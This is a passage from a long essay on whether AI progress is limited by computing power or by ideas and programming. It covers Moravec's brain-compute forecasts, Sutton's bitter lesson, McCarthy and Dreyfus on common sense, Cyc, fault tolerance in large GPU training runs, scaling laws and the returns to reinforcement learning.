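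This position is sensible, but it replaces the simple rule that AI improves as fast as its computers do with one in which progress depends on both people and machines. Hanson pointed out that the model leaves out how many trials are needed and how that number depends on each. He also noticed that, oddly, if adding workers never becomes less productive, the best plan under the model is to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware becomes cheap enough.

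Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of fields. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided them because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was knowledge, and Hanson questioned whether faster machines would help with those.

Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that it requires both trillions of operations per second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster machines would speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he trusted that a commercial robot industry would do this work step by step, as evolution had.

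### Sutton's bitter lesson

Machine learning later provided a better answer to Hanson, because a program that learns from examples uses computing to acquire knowledge. Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of learning by trial and error, made this the centre of his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, the methods that won by a large margin were general ones that could use more computation. He named two, search and learning.

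His explanation is that most researchers work as though the available computing will stay the same. On that assumption, the main way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject, and this does help at first. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more of it becomes available. The built-in knowledge then makes the program harder to scale up, and a simpler program overtakes it.

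Sutton's examples include chess, speech recognition, Go and computer vision. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Early Go researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, but this effort proved useless or worse once others applied search on a large scale. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes with neural networks.

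Sutton's examples don't fit his lesson perfectly. Deep Blue won with massive search, as he wrote, but Moravec noted that it also used scoring rules that grandmasters had helped tune and a large database of openings and endgames. Modern vision networks also keep some human insight, as Sutton acknowledged, including convolution, which applies the same small calculation at every position in an image. His history is good evidence against building in detailed knowledge of a subject, but weaker evidence that machines matter more than ideas, because people had to invent the methods that could use the machines.

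Unlike Moravec, Sutton did not say how much computing would be enough or when it would be available. He also did not deny that requirements grow. The methods he recommended use all the computing anyone can provide, and his case for them depends on computing getting cheaper. Someone who accepts the bitter lesson therefore has more reason to worry if hardware stops improving.

### Moravec's forecast and today's chips

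Moravec came to doubt his date. Grace (2015) notes that by 2009 he was allowing another 20 to 30 years, apparently because costs were no longer falling as fast. Home computers had reached only about 10,000 MIPS. But that same year, the Foresight Institute's writer was surprised to find graphics chips that did a couple of trillion operations a second for about $500. These chips, developed for video games, were some 200 times as fast as Moravec's figure for home computers and made his original date plausible again.

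An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, on 16-bit numbers. If one FLOP counts as one of Moravec's instructions, that is ten times his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for the brain. But an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, and Moravec was forecasting a $1,000 machine. In 2020 a leading AI chip did up to 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, so $1,000 bought about 10^13. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, a tenfold improvement takes between five and six years, so $1,000 would buy 10^14 FLOP/s in about 2026. Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), called the 1988 version of the forecast remarkably accurate.

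The comparison favors the chips, because they reach such speeds only on work that suits them. Moravec made this distinction for Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 for general work. Memory is further behind. He estimated that the brain stores about 100 million megabytes, and an H100 holds 80,000, so it would take more than a thousand H100s to match one brain.

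The target is also very uncertain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to narrow this range, consulting more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

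Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought various models of how the brain learns would also fit within this range. Moravec's figure of 10^14 falls inside it too.

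His retina method holds up less well. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's summary of the work, points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For instance, it can anticipate motion and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Carlsmith was very unsure of those estimates, and the networks may use more computation than necessary. But if the estimates are right, Moravec's total is close to Carlsmith's partly by luck.

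### Running a mind and training one

Carlsmith compared his task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing one. The existing bridge can show that a certain number is enough, but a better design might need far fewer, and the bricks must still be assembled. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, some 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody could make it think like a person. Matching the estimated speed removes one reason for saying that human-level AI is impossible on existing machines, but it doesn't provide the program needed to achieve it.

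Developers now produce AI programs by training, which takes far more calculation than running the result once. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's summary uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, that would process the training examples and copy the results into every robot. But his forecast included only the cost of the computer that runs the finished mind.

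A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 years performs about 6 × 10^23 operations, and the training run for Grok 4 used about 800 times as many. Moravec was also wrong about the kind of program. Huxiu reports that he had expected engineers to design the parts of an artificial mind and code its abilities, and hadn't taken neural networks seriously, although Geoffrey Hinton was developing them down the corridor at Carnegie Mellon. He still considers AI broadly on schedule.

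In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used brain comparisons to estimate how much calculation it would take to train a human-level system, rather than to run one. Her forecast, known as Bio Anchors, used several guesses, including the total calculation done by all animal brains in evolutionary history. She then estimated when developers could afford to train such a system, and arrived at the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this date now looks much too late, but that the brain comparisons were not the main cause, since keeping only the most plausible guess barely changes the result.

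Cotra's error was to underestimate the growth of effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more machines. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data put the figure at 10.7, mostly because methods had improved much faster than she assumed. Effective computing had to grow by a factor of about a trillion, which takes about 22 years at her rate and less than 12 at the later one.

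## The view that the obstacle is the programs themselves

Since the 1970s, McCarthy had considered methods, the factor Cotra underestimated, more important than machines. He thought AI lacked the right programs far more than it lacked speed, and that faster machines would mostly make the wrong programs run faster.

His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* reject the essay's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed. McCarthy called this "simply false" and checked it with Moravec's own figures. At a thousand operations per image and 160 seconds for each, the PDP-10 would need

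1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds

which is just under two days. A newer machine, the KL-10, would need less than nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force solution, he could have shown it working on one picture.

This is a good test, because someone with the right program and a slow computer can still show that the program works, even if it takes a long time. But Moravec's later description of AI research as trial and error suggests a reply. At two days per picture, a researcher can try fewer than 200 pictures a year, which is too few to develop a vision program by trial and error.

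McCarthy believed that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if somebody programmed them well enough. His concession about Moravec's millionfold increase is consistent with this belief if fast machines help people discover programs that slow machines could have run. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still thought the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a computer needed a lot of calculation to match a person, he took this as proof that its designers didn't understand how to do the task efficiently.

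The image-recognition network in Carlsmith's summary partly supports McCarthy's view. At a million operations per second, roughly the speed of AI programs during Moravec's long stall, a computer with enough memory could use the network to classify a picture in under three hours. Training the network would take the same computer more than 300,000 years. An old machine could have run a good vision program very slowly, but it couldn't have produced one by training. McCarthy, however, expected people to work out the program themselves.

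### What a program can express

In *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy told Schwartz that the main difficulty was the epistemological problem of what a program needs to know about the world and in what terms it can express that knowledge. He distinguished this, as he had in an earlier paper with Pat Hayes, from the heuristic problem of finding an answer efficiently once the knowledge is there, which includes the combinatorial explosion. AI programs used too narrow a set of terms to state the common sense they needed, and nobody could yet say in general what information a person in a given situation has and uses. Robots, too, would need new concepts for what they can know about physical objects, as well as better algorithms for handling them.

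One of his examples was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments. Within its limits, it did better than medical students and practising doctors. But it had terms only for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and none for patients, doctors, hospitals or death. A faster computer would have let MYCIN give the same advice sooner, but the program still couldn't have allowed for a patient's death or move to another hospital.

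McCarthy had made a similar point in his review of Lighthill's report. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it. Lighthill was disappointed that people had to put detailed knowledge into every successful program. McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed how hard it is to find any way of representing that knowledge.

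Lighthill had also pointed out that conventional engineers were landing aircraft automatically without AI. McCarthy replied that their systems relied on radio signals giving the plane's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. A system landing on a dirt strip would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and watch for cows and potholes.

In both chess and Go, programs overtook people before anyone had the understanding that McCarthy thought necessary. He expected that programs would not play chess at master level until programmers could give them the kind of general patterns that human masters recognise. Hitech then reached master strength with what he admitted was more brute force than he thought necessary, and Deep Blue went further. In 2007 he blamed the weakness of Go programs on their inability to divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then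 consider how they interact. AlphaGo succeeded without its designers programming that ability by hand.

### Whether anyone can write common sense down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also thought that knowledge was the obstacle, but he doubted that anyone could put it into a form that a computer could use. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of betting on horses. A gambler usually considers the horse's age, past performance and jockey, and a program could do this too, perhaps better than most gamblers. But occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might matter, so a program that tries to check them all will never finish, and one that skips some to save time will sometimes miss an important one. Dreyfus considered this difficulty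 merely practical in chess, because the rules settle what can matter.

Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, added a children's story. Janet wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, but Penny tells her that Jack has a kite and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old knows that the new kite is the one that would go back to the shop. A programmer might add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but that isn't true of marbles or cookies. Those exceptions have exceptions too, such as a child who has too many marbles. Dreyfus concluded that common sense consists mostly of skills. Children learn how water behaves by playing with it, without needing a theory of water.

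In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) had answered an earlier version of this argument by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. He agreed that the problem of common sense was unsolved but argued that this didn't prove it unsolvable. Researchers had formulated the problem only in the 1950s, and an important tool for it, a kind of logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, appeared in the late 1970s. He also noted that the brothers relied on an ability to recognise similar situations but didn't describe how it worked.

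His best argument was that people combine facts from different sources. Sherlock Holmes knew that a dog hadn't barked and that the horse trainer was the dog's master, and he inferred that the trainer had stolen the horse. It is hard to see how someone could do this if they had learned each skill separately.

Language models seem to support Dreyfus's doubts about rules. Nobody writes rules about kites for these models, and training on enormous numbers of examples covers many of the exceptions too. But he seems to have been wrong about computers. In 1965 he expected that significant progress on such tasks would need an entirely different sort of machine, and language models run on digital computers.

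### Cyc

The most ambitious attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, wrote that large programs were limited because they broke down in situations their builders hadn't foreseen and took too much labour to build. One large store of everyday knowledge was supposed to solve both problems. A program that got stuck could fall back on general knowledge or on an analogy with a distant subject. Adding knowledge would get easier as the store grew, because a person could copy a similar entry and change the details.

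The team estimated the labour from a one-volume encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. If each person entered a paragraph a day, the job would take about 150 person-years.

But an encyclopedia leaves out what its readers already know, and Cyc needed that too. An article on coke, the fuel, didn't explain why anyone would make it. The team had to add that people run industrial processes when the products are worth more than what goes into them. Another example was a pair of sentences reporting that Napoleon had died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened. To connect them, a program needs the facts that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people travels, and that people react only to events they have heard about. In 1985 the average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that this would fall to about one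 for every ten articles after the first few thousand.

By 1995, according to a later article also titled *CYC*, the project had taken a person-century of work and the team had written about a million statements by hand, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives the final totals as 2,000 person-years, $200 million and about 30 million statements, or 15,000 per person-year. The average pace therefore rose by only about half, far less than Lenat had hoped. The total needed was also far larger than early guesses. Dreyfus recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had once thought 100,000 facts would be enough for common sense.

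The number of statements understates what the team achieved, because some statements cover many cases. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc distinguishes kinds of living things. A separate rule for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds, such as moose and mice, would take about a hundred million rules. Instead, the team wrote a single rule that no two biological groups overlap unless one contains the other.

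When Lenat's company, Cycorp, tried larger teams, total productivity generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of management grew longer.

Cyc's designers adopted McCarthy's distinction by separating the language for stating knowledge from the methods for reasoning with it, but they found that speed mattered too. The language was about as expressive as English, and general-purpose reasoning in it was too slow to be practical. The general theorem prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. By 2023 Cyc had over 1,100 specialised reasoning methods instead, including one for balancing chemical equations. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another method based on their answers.

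This is close to the subject-by-subject labour that Lighthill described in 1973. Cyc's builders made real progress on the problem McCarthy considered primary, but then ran into the one he considered secondary. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually start learning for itself by reading, and Liu calls the project a failure because this never happened.

### Replacing the labour with compute

Language models learn from text without a hand-built knowledge base like Cyc. In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on trillions of words.

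Experts had expected progress on knowledge and its representation to come before progress on learning. Lenat and his colleagues wrote in 1985 that machine learning had trouble scaling up because it lacked a large base of real-world knowledge. McCarthy reported in his review of Lighthill that most AI researchers wanted more progress on representing knowledge before they expected programs to acquire it. As late as 2007 he warned that a program can learn only what its formalism can represent, and that nearly all learning systems were very limited in what they could represent. Neural networks avoided this difficulty because training forms the representation, so no programmer has to choose its terms.

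Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips over 54 days. That comes to about 2,400 chip-years, close to the 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc. The units aren't equivalent, though. Meta could fit 2,400 chip-years into less than two months by running the chips side by side, while Cycorp got less done when it added people. The price of a given level of chip performance also falls over time, while the cost of hiring skilled logicians generally doesn't.

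Lenat and Marcus thought this exchange made programs less reliable. ChatGPT wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. Cyc could list every step behind an answer and the source of each fact. Examples from 2023 are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The wish for reasoning that a person can check is less dated, and they proposed combining the approaches to get it.

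Training didn't make programmers unnecessary either. People still had to invent the learning methods, which supports McCarthy's view that AI needed new ideas. Programmers also took on a new kind of work, writing the large amount of software that keeps a model's training running, though they write very little of what the model knows.

### Keeping thousands of chips busy

A large training run proceeds in short steps. In each step, every chip processes part of a batch of data, the chips combine their results, and the system updates the model's weights. Each chip normally has to wait for the others, so one faulty chip can stop the run. Engineers or their software then have to find the fault, replace the machine and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

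*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs accounted for 30 percent of the total and the GPUs' memory for another 17 percent. Meta still kept the run doing useful training more than 90 percent of the time.

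The individual parts were quite reliable. An interruption every 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips works out to one per chip about every 51,000 hours, or nearly six years. But the time between interruptions shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, so a run on 100,000 chips of the same quality would stop about every half hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that passes data between chips, gives a similar estimate for network connections. Even if each connection lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably see its first failure within half an hour.

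Meta's engineers found the problem somewhat worse than that. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimated a failure every 18 minutes at this scale. Restarting also took longer as the cluster grew. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole recovery took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to shorten it. The share of time left for training was

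(18 − 10) / 18 = 44 percent

Their solution was to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The returning group fetches the current weights from the others during their next step and contributes nothing to that step's update, so that all the copies match afterwards. This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time to 80 percent. Better programming alone let the same chips do about 1.8 times as much training.

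The team measured the shorter delay on 98,000 GPUs, but used only 256 to test whether the method harms the finished model. They found no significant harm at that size and had to extrapolate to the full cluster.

Google used a similar approach for its Gemini 2.5 models. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. The system continued with fewer chips while it replaced the faulty ones, so each interruption caused a delay of tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more.

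| Training run | Chips | Share of time spent training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Three-month ByteDance run | 9,600 | up to 97% | Wan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Later Meta run | about 32,000 | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta at full scale, old method | about 100,000 | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues |
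| Meta at full scale, new method | about 100,000 | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |

These shares don't measure how fast the chips did arithmetic while the run was going. The low figures that Fu quoted for DeepSeek-V3 and xAI do, and a run can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Time losses seem harder to avoid in larger runs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a productive share of 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run and 93 percent for Gemini 2.5.

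A chip that breaks outright is easier to deal with than one that keeps working but gives wrong answers. In Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs, corrupted numbers caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven machines. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Google automated much of this search by immediately repeating any suspicious step and comparing the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a hardware fault.

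Much of the remaining work comes from people changing the program while it runs. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in all 778,135 language-model training jobs on ByteDance's main platform over three months. They found 38,236 failures with a clear error message and 5,948 without one, such as jobs that hung. Engineers also stopped jobs on purpose 9,582 times, mainly to change the code or try new settings. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. In the Gemini 2.5 run, about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging the model.

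All this takes a lot of skilled work, but it has slowed leading developers surprisingly little. If training compute grows fivefold a year, losing 10 percent of a run's time sets a developer back about three and a half weeks. A run that spends 80 percent of its time on effective training sets the developer back about seven weeks, and one that spends 44 percent, about six months. Companies may be more likely to publish their successes, so the average run could be worse.

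### When AI writes the code

If programming is the obstacle, AI systems that write programs might remove it. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that these systems move the difficulty to code review, in which people check a proposed change before accepting it. Writing a change used to take longer than reviewing it, so reviewers could mostly keep up. Programmers now tell him they no longer know what is in their own code.

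His example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. If proposals keep arriving faster than people can deal with them, the queue grows without limit. Some of the changes go out of date before anyone looks at them. Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposals from anyone not already trusted.

Suppose a team spends half its time writing code and the other half deciding what to write, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing instant, the team can at most double its output. But if the other half then takes 50 percent longer because nobody on the team is familiar with the code, each change takes 75 percent of the original time, and the team gets only a third more done.

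Ronacher expects machines to do a lot of the reviewing as well. But he thinks people must remain responsible for what they release, which requires understanding it. This limit is partly a choice, because a company could accept code that no person has read and rely on its tests and automated reviewers. Ronacher offers no measurements, and a public project that takes contributions from strangers is a poor guide to a laboratory where colleagues check each other's work.

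Some errors in training runs appear only at full scale. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, 62 crashes involved a program trying to use memory it shouldn't. Engineers traced 41 to their own code and 21 to the hardware or its supporting software. When a job fails just after a code update, it is hard to tell whether the new code or a machine caused the failure, so more frequent updates could make faults harder to find. AI can make it easy to write many versions of a program, but the compute needed to test them is still expensive. Salpekar and colleagues couldn't repeat their largest recovery experiments to filter out chance variation, because each one tied up so many GPUs.

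McCarthy thought the main obstacle was missing ideas, not the work of writing code. In 2007 he considered whether an AI system could make itself more intelligent by thinking about AI. He thought it could, but that the programs of the time weren't good enough to begin. An AI that turns a clear specification into code doesn't solve this problem, since someone still has to know what to specify. To solve it, AI systems would have to come up with the missing ideas themselves.

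## How steeply requirements rise with performance

The argument that progress must slow depends on how much more compute each further step of improvement takes. Dettmers's claim that every equal step multiplies the compute required needs evidence, and Neil Thompson of MIT and two colleagues had already gathered some in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). They studied five fields that have records of both how well programs performed and how much computing they used: chess, Go, temperature forecasting, predicting how proteins fold, and choosing where to drill for oil.

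For each field, the team plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale multiply computing power by the same factor, so the slope of the line is the improvement in performance that comes with a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing | Variation in performance that the line accounts for | Data points |
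|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The US weather agency, NOAA, cut the error in its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power removes a third of a degree of error, removing one more degree would take about 1,000 times as much computing power. NOAA's computing power grew by about half each year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold increase would take roughly 17 years.

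Oil is a harsher case because companies drill the easiest wells first. With computing held constant, BP's success rate fell by about 14 percentage points a year. Since a tenfold increase in computing added 43 points, BP would have had to multiply its computing by about 2.1 every year to keep its success rate steady, but it managed about 1.7. These figures are rough because they come from one company, after the team dropped three others for lack of good data.

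Economists usually assume a power law, in which output grows as the input raised to a fixed exponent. Thompson and colleagues fitted that form too and got exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. In chess the exponent was 0.05, so doubling the computing power raises a program's rating by about 3.5 percent. With exponents this small, a power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart over the range of the data, and both imply that large increases in computing power bring small gains.

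### Chess speed and playing strength

The chess records run from 1957 to 2019 and measure computing in positions examined per second. Speed grew by 38 percent a year and ratings rose by about 38 points a year. IBM's engineers had used a similar rule when they planned Deep Blue, expecting 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed. (The paper gives two totals for the growth in chess computing, a factor of 10^8 and a factor of 140. Only the first fits 38 percent a year over the whole period.)

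By the search arithmetic given earlier, a tenfold increase in computing adds roughly one level of search, and with it 242 rating points. Under the rating formula, a program with that advantage takes about 80 percent of the game points, or four for every one it gives up. Another tenfold increase adds another 242 rating points and raises the ratio against the original program to 16 to one. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same amount to the rating but multiplies the ratio of game points by four, so how steeply requirements seem to rise depends on which measure of performance is used.

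The 88 percent in the table probably overstates the contribution of faster computers to progress in computer chess. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so fitting a line to the results attributes some of the gains from better programming to computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use faster computers. They also mention a test which found that a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level.

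They defend the claim that computing causes the improvement by citing experiments in the fields themselves. For example, NOAA's staff can let a forecast that must finish in one hour run for two, to find out whether a machine twice as fast would be worth buying. Such experiments are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't show how much of the past improvement came from it. The evidence is weakest for protein folding, where only five of the roughly 200 papers the team reviewed gave enough information to work out the computing used.

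### Scaling laws

Language models allow a cleaner test, because a developer can use one method to train many models of different sizes and compare them. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022 with more than 400 models, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average error, or loss, when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p. Complete confidence in the right token scores 0, and a probability of one in ten scores 2.3.
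- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.
- A and B are fitted constants that set how much error comes from having too few weights and too little data.
- a and b are fitted exponents that set how fast those two errors shrink as N and D grow.

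The original fit gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. To halve the reducible error, meaning everything except E, a developer can halve both of the other terms. Halving A/N^a requires N^0.34 to double, so N has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7. In the same way, D has to grow by 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, because every token passes through every weight, so the compute has to grow by

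7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91

Halving both terms together is also the way to do it that uses the least compute, provided the developer had already balanced model size and data well. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so the required increase takes about 2.8 years.

Hoffmann's team put E at 1.69, A at 406 and B at 411. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Using 91 times as much computation would cut the reducible part, the last two terms, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but would cut the whole error by only 6 percent.

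In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With these exponents, halving the reducible error takes a model 7.2 times as large and 6.5 times as much data, which together require about 47 times the compute. This small change in the exponents cuts the estimated compute nearly in half, which is a reason to distrust any long extrapolation from such a formula.

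The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a much larger figure in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays on how much compute AI progress takes. He says compute has to double 20 times, a factor of about a million, for the error to halve. He takes this from the slope of earlier scaling-law charts, which treat the whole error as reducible. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's whole error, because half of 1.94 is less than E. Halving the error can therefore take about 50, 90 or a million times as much compute, or be impossible, depending on the fit and on which error one means.

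### A sudden fall in the error

Until late 2026, the leading companies rarely published the errors of their own models. In November, OpenAI released the perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is e^L, so it contains the same information as L. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to adopt perplexity in shared safety standards.

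*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to models' error in predicting computer code that OpenAI kept out of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

The chart plots error against release date, so the sharp fall could come from much more compute or from better methods. It therefore doesn't refute the view that each step takes more compute than the last. The forum writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training. When it finally succeeded, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. On this account, the curve bends sharply because OpenAI fell behind and then caught up, and the compute needed for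 each step needn't have changed. The figures don't include the compute used for each model, so they can't show whether it did.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the equivalent curve for Anthropic and calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, loss doesn't measure what the model learns in the second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

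### Returns to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a program or another model marks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to good marks. Companies have used RL since 2024 to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The model learns little per operation in RL, because it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In pretraining, it gets a correction at every token.

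Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated the returns from charts that OpenAI had published by November 2025. One of them shows how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to think about its answers, its score rose from about 20 percent to about 80. A hundred times as much RL raised the score only from about 33 percent to 66, a slope half as steep. To go from 20 to 80 percent through RL, OpenAI would have to multiply the RL compute by 100 twice over:

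100 × 100 = 10,000

Ord checked this against o3, the next model in the series. Across both models, a 10,000-fold increase in RL raised the score from about 26 percent to 88 percent. He also found that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its performance with about a third of the tokens.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two older estimates that 100 times as much pretraining compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, matching 100 times as much pretraining would take a million times as much RL. Pretraining compute grew about 100-fold from each early GPT model to the next.

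Ord argues that reasoning models improved quickly despite these poor returns because RL started from almost nothing. Suppose RL used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining in o1 and 10 percent in o3. That tenfold increase would have raised total training compute by only about 9 percent. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute. After that, ten times as much RL requires nearly ten times as much total compute. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase in RL for Grok 4 would require replacing every chip in xAI's data center with five data centers.

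Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that more inference is often more efficient than more RL, as long as the model can solve the task at all. But RL also enables models to solve some tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have solved, and a ratio of 10,000 to 100 leaves those out. The evidence is also thin, since OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and there are few points for fitting a slope. In one study of RL methods, at much smaller scales, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. The slope for o1 may be a poor guide to what came later, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a tiny part of its costs.

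Ord's figure is best read as an estimate of how much compute improvement required with the methods of 2024 and early 2025. His point about the small starting base holds despite the criticism. Even with a steeper slope, each tenfold increase in RL compute would raise total compute nearly tenfold once RL makes up most of the total.

### Longer reasoning and more agents

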